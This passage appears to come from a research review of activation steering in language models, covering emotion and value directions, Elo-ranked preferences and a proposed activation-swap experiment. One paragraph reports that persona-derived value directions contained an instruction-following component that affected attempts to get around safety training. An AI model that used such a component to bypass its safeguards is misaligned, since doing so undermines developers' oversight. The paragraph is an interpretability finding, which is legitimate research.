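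Successful steering alone is poor evidence of a well-organised concept. Abootorabi and colleagues compared methods that average over contrasting texts with methods that search for a change that produces the desired output. Both steered about equally well. In the base model, however, the directions from output-based methods matched Schwartz's circle at only 0.03 to 0.12, below the 0.22 they measured in activations without steering. A direction can evidently make a model talk like someone who values tradition without being sensibly related to the model's other values.

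Steering can also work in one format and fail in another. Frising and Balcells could shift which statements about extraversion a model picked from a list, but had limited influence on what it wrote freely. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three blinded raters agreed that steering between joy and anger changed the tone as intended. But steering toward anger produced mostly garbled profanity, which hardly counts as using the concept correctly.

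### A concept of emotion or an emotion?

Steering also changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated preferences. The researchers had it choose between pairs of activities and ranked the activities with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

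These findings are better evidence that the model understands emotions than that it has them. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results don't imply any subjective experience. The directions track whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, which may be the user's or a story character's. A writer needs the same concepts to keep track of a frightened character. The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state and didn't find one. A probe for it did well on their own test dialogues, but the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that the model's emotion representations affect the output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals.

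For values, *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* gives a more specific reason to keep the two questions apart. Directions computed from responses to prompts such as "You value Stimulation" contained a component that made the model more likely to follow instructions in general. This component also affected attempts to get around a model's safety training. A direction found through persona prompting may therefore partly represent instruction-following, and it shouldn't count as the model's own trait.

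### A stronger causal experiment

The evidence so far leaves open whether a model uses its representation of, say, neuroticism when it goes from one questionnaire to another. An experiment could test this by exchanging only that part of the activations between two students. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be a neuroticism direction of length 1, and let $\mathbf{h}_A$ and $\mathbf{h}_B$ be the activations for students A and B at the same point in the prompt. The researcher replaces A's position along the direction with B's and leaves everything else as it was:

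$$\mathbf{h}_A' = \mathbf{h}_A + (\mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{h}_B - \mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{h}_A)\,\mathbf{u}$$

Suppose the model predicts a loneliness of 2.0 for A, who is calm, and 3.0 for B, who worries a lot. If exchanging their positions along the direction being tested raises the prediction for A to 2.6, that direction can account for 60% of the difference between them. The same exchange along a random direction should change the predictions very little. Unlike ordinary steering, an exchange keeps the change within the range that real students produce, so it is less likely to push the model into a state that never occurs otherwise.

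The direction should come from texts without questionnaire items or trait words, such as Keeman-style scenes, and the researchers should choose the layer in advance. Answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed loneliness items should then shift in opposite ways, while answers about unrelated constructs stay the same. An exchange along a general good–bad direction should work less well. If it worked equally well, the model would be relying on a general impression of good or bad.

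A complete success would show that the model connects two constructs, worry and loneliness, across different wordings, and that the connection can be traced to a particular part of the calculation. This is close to what Beckmann and Queloz mean by grasping a connection, although someone could still call it an association learned from text. Running the experiment on Qwen 14B Base would be especially useful. If the exchange changed its answers too, the measurement would have failed to detect geometry that was there. If the exchange had no effect in the base model but worked in the instruct version, the two models would probably be reaching similar answers in different ways.
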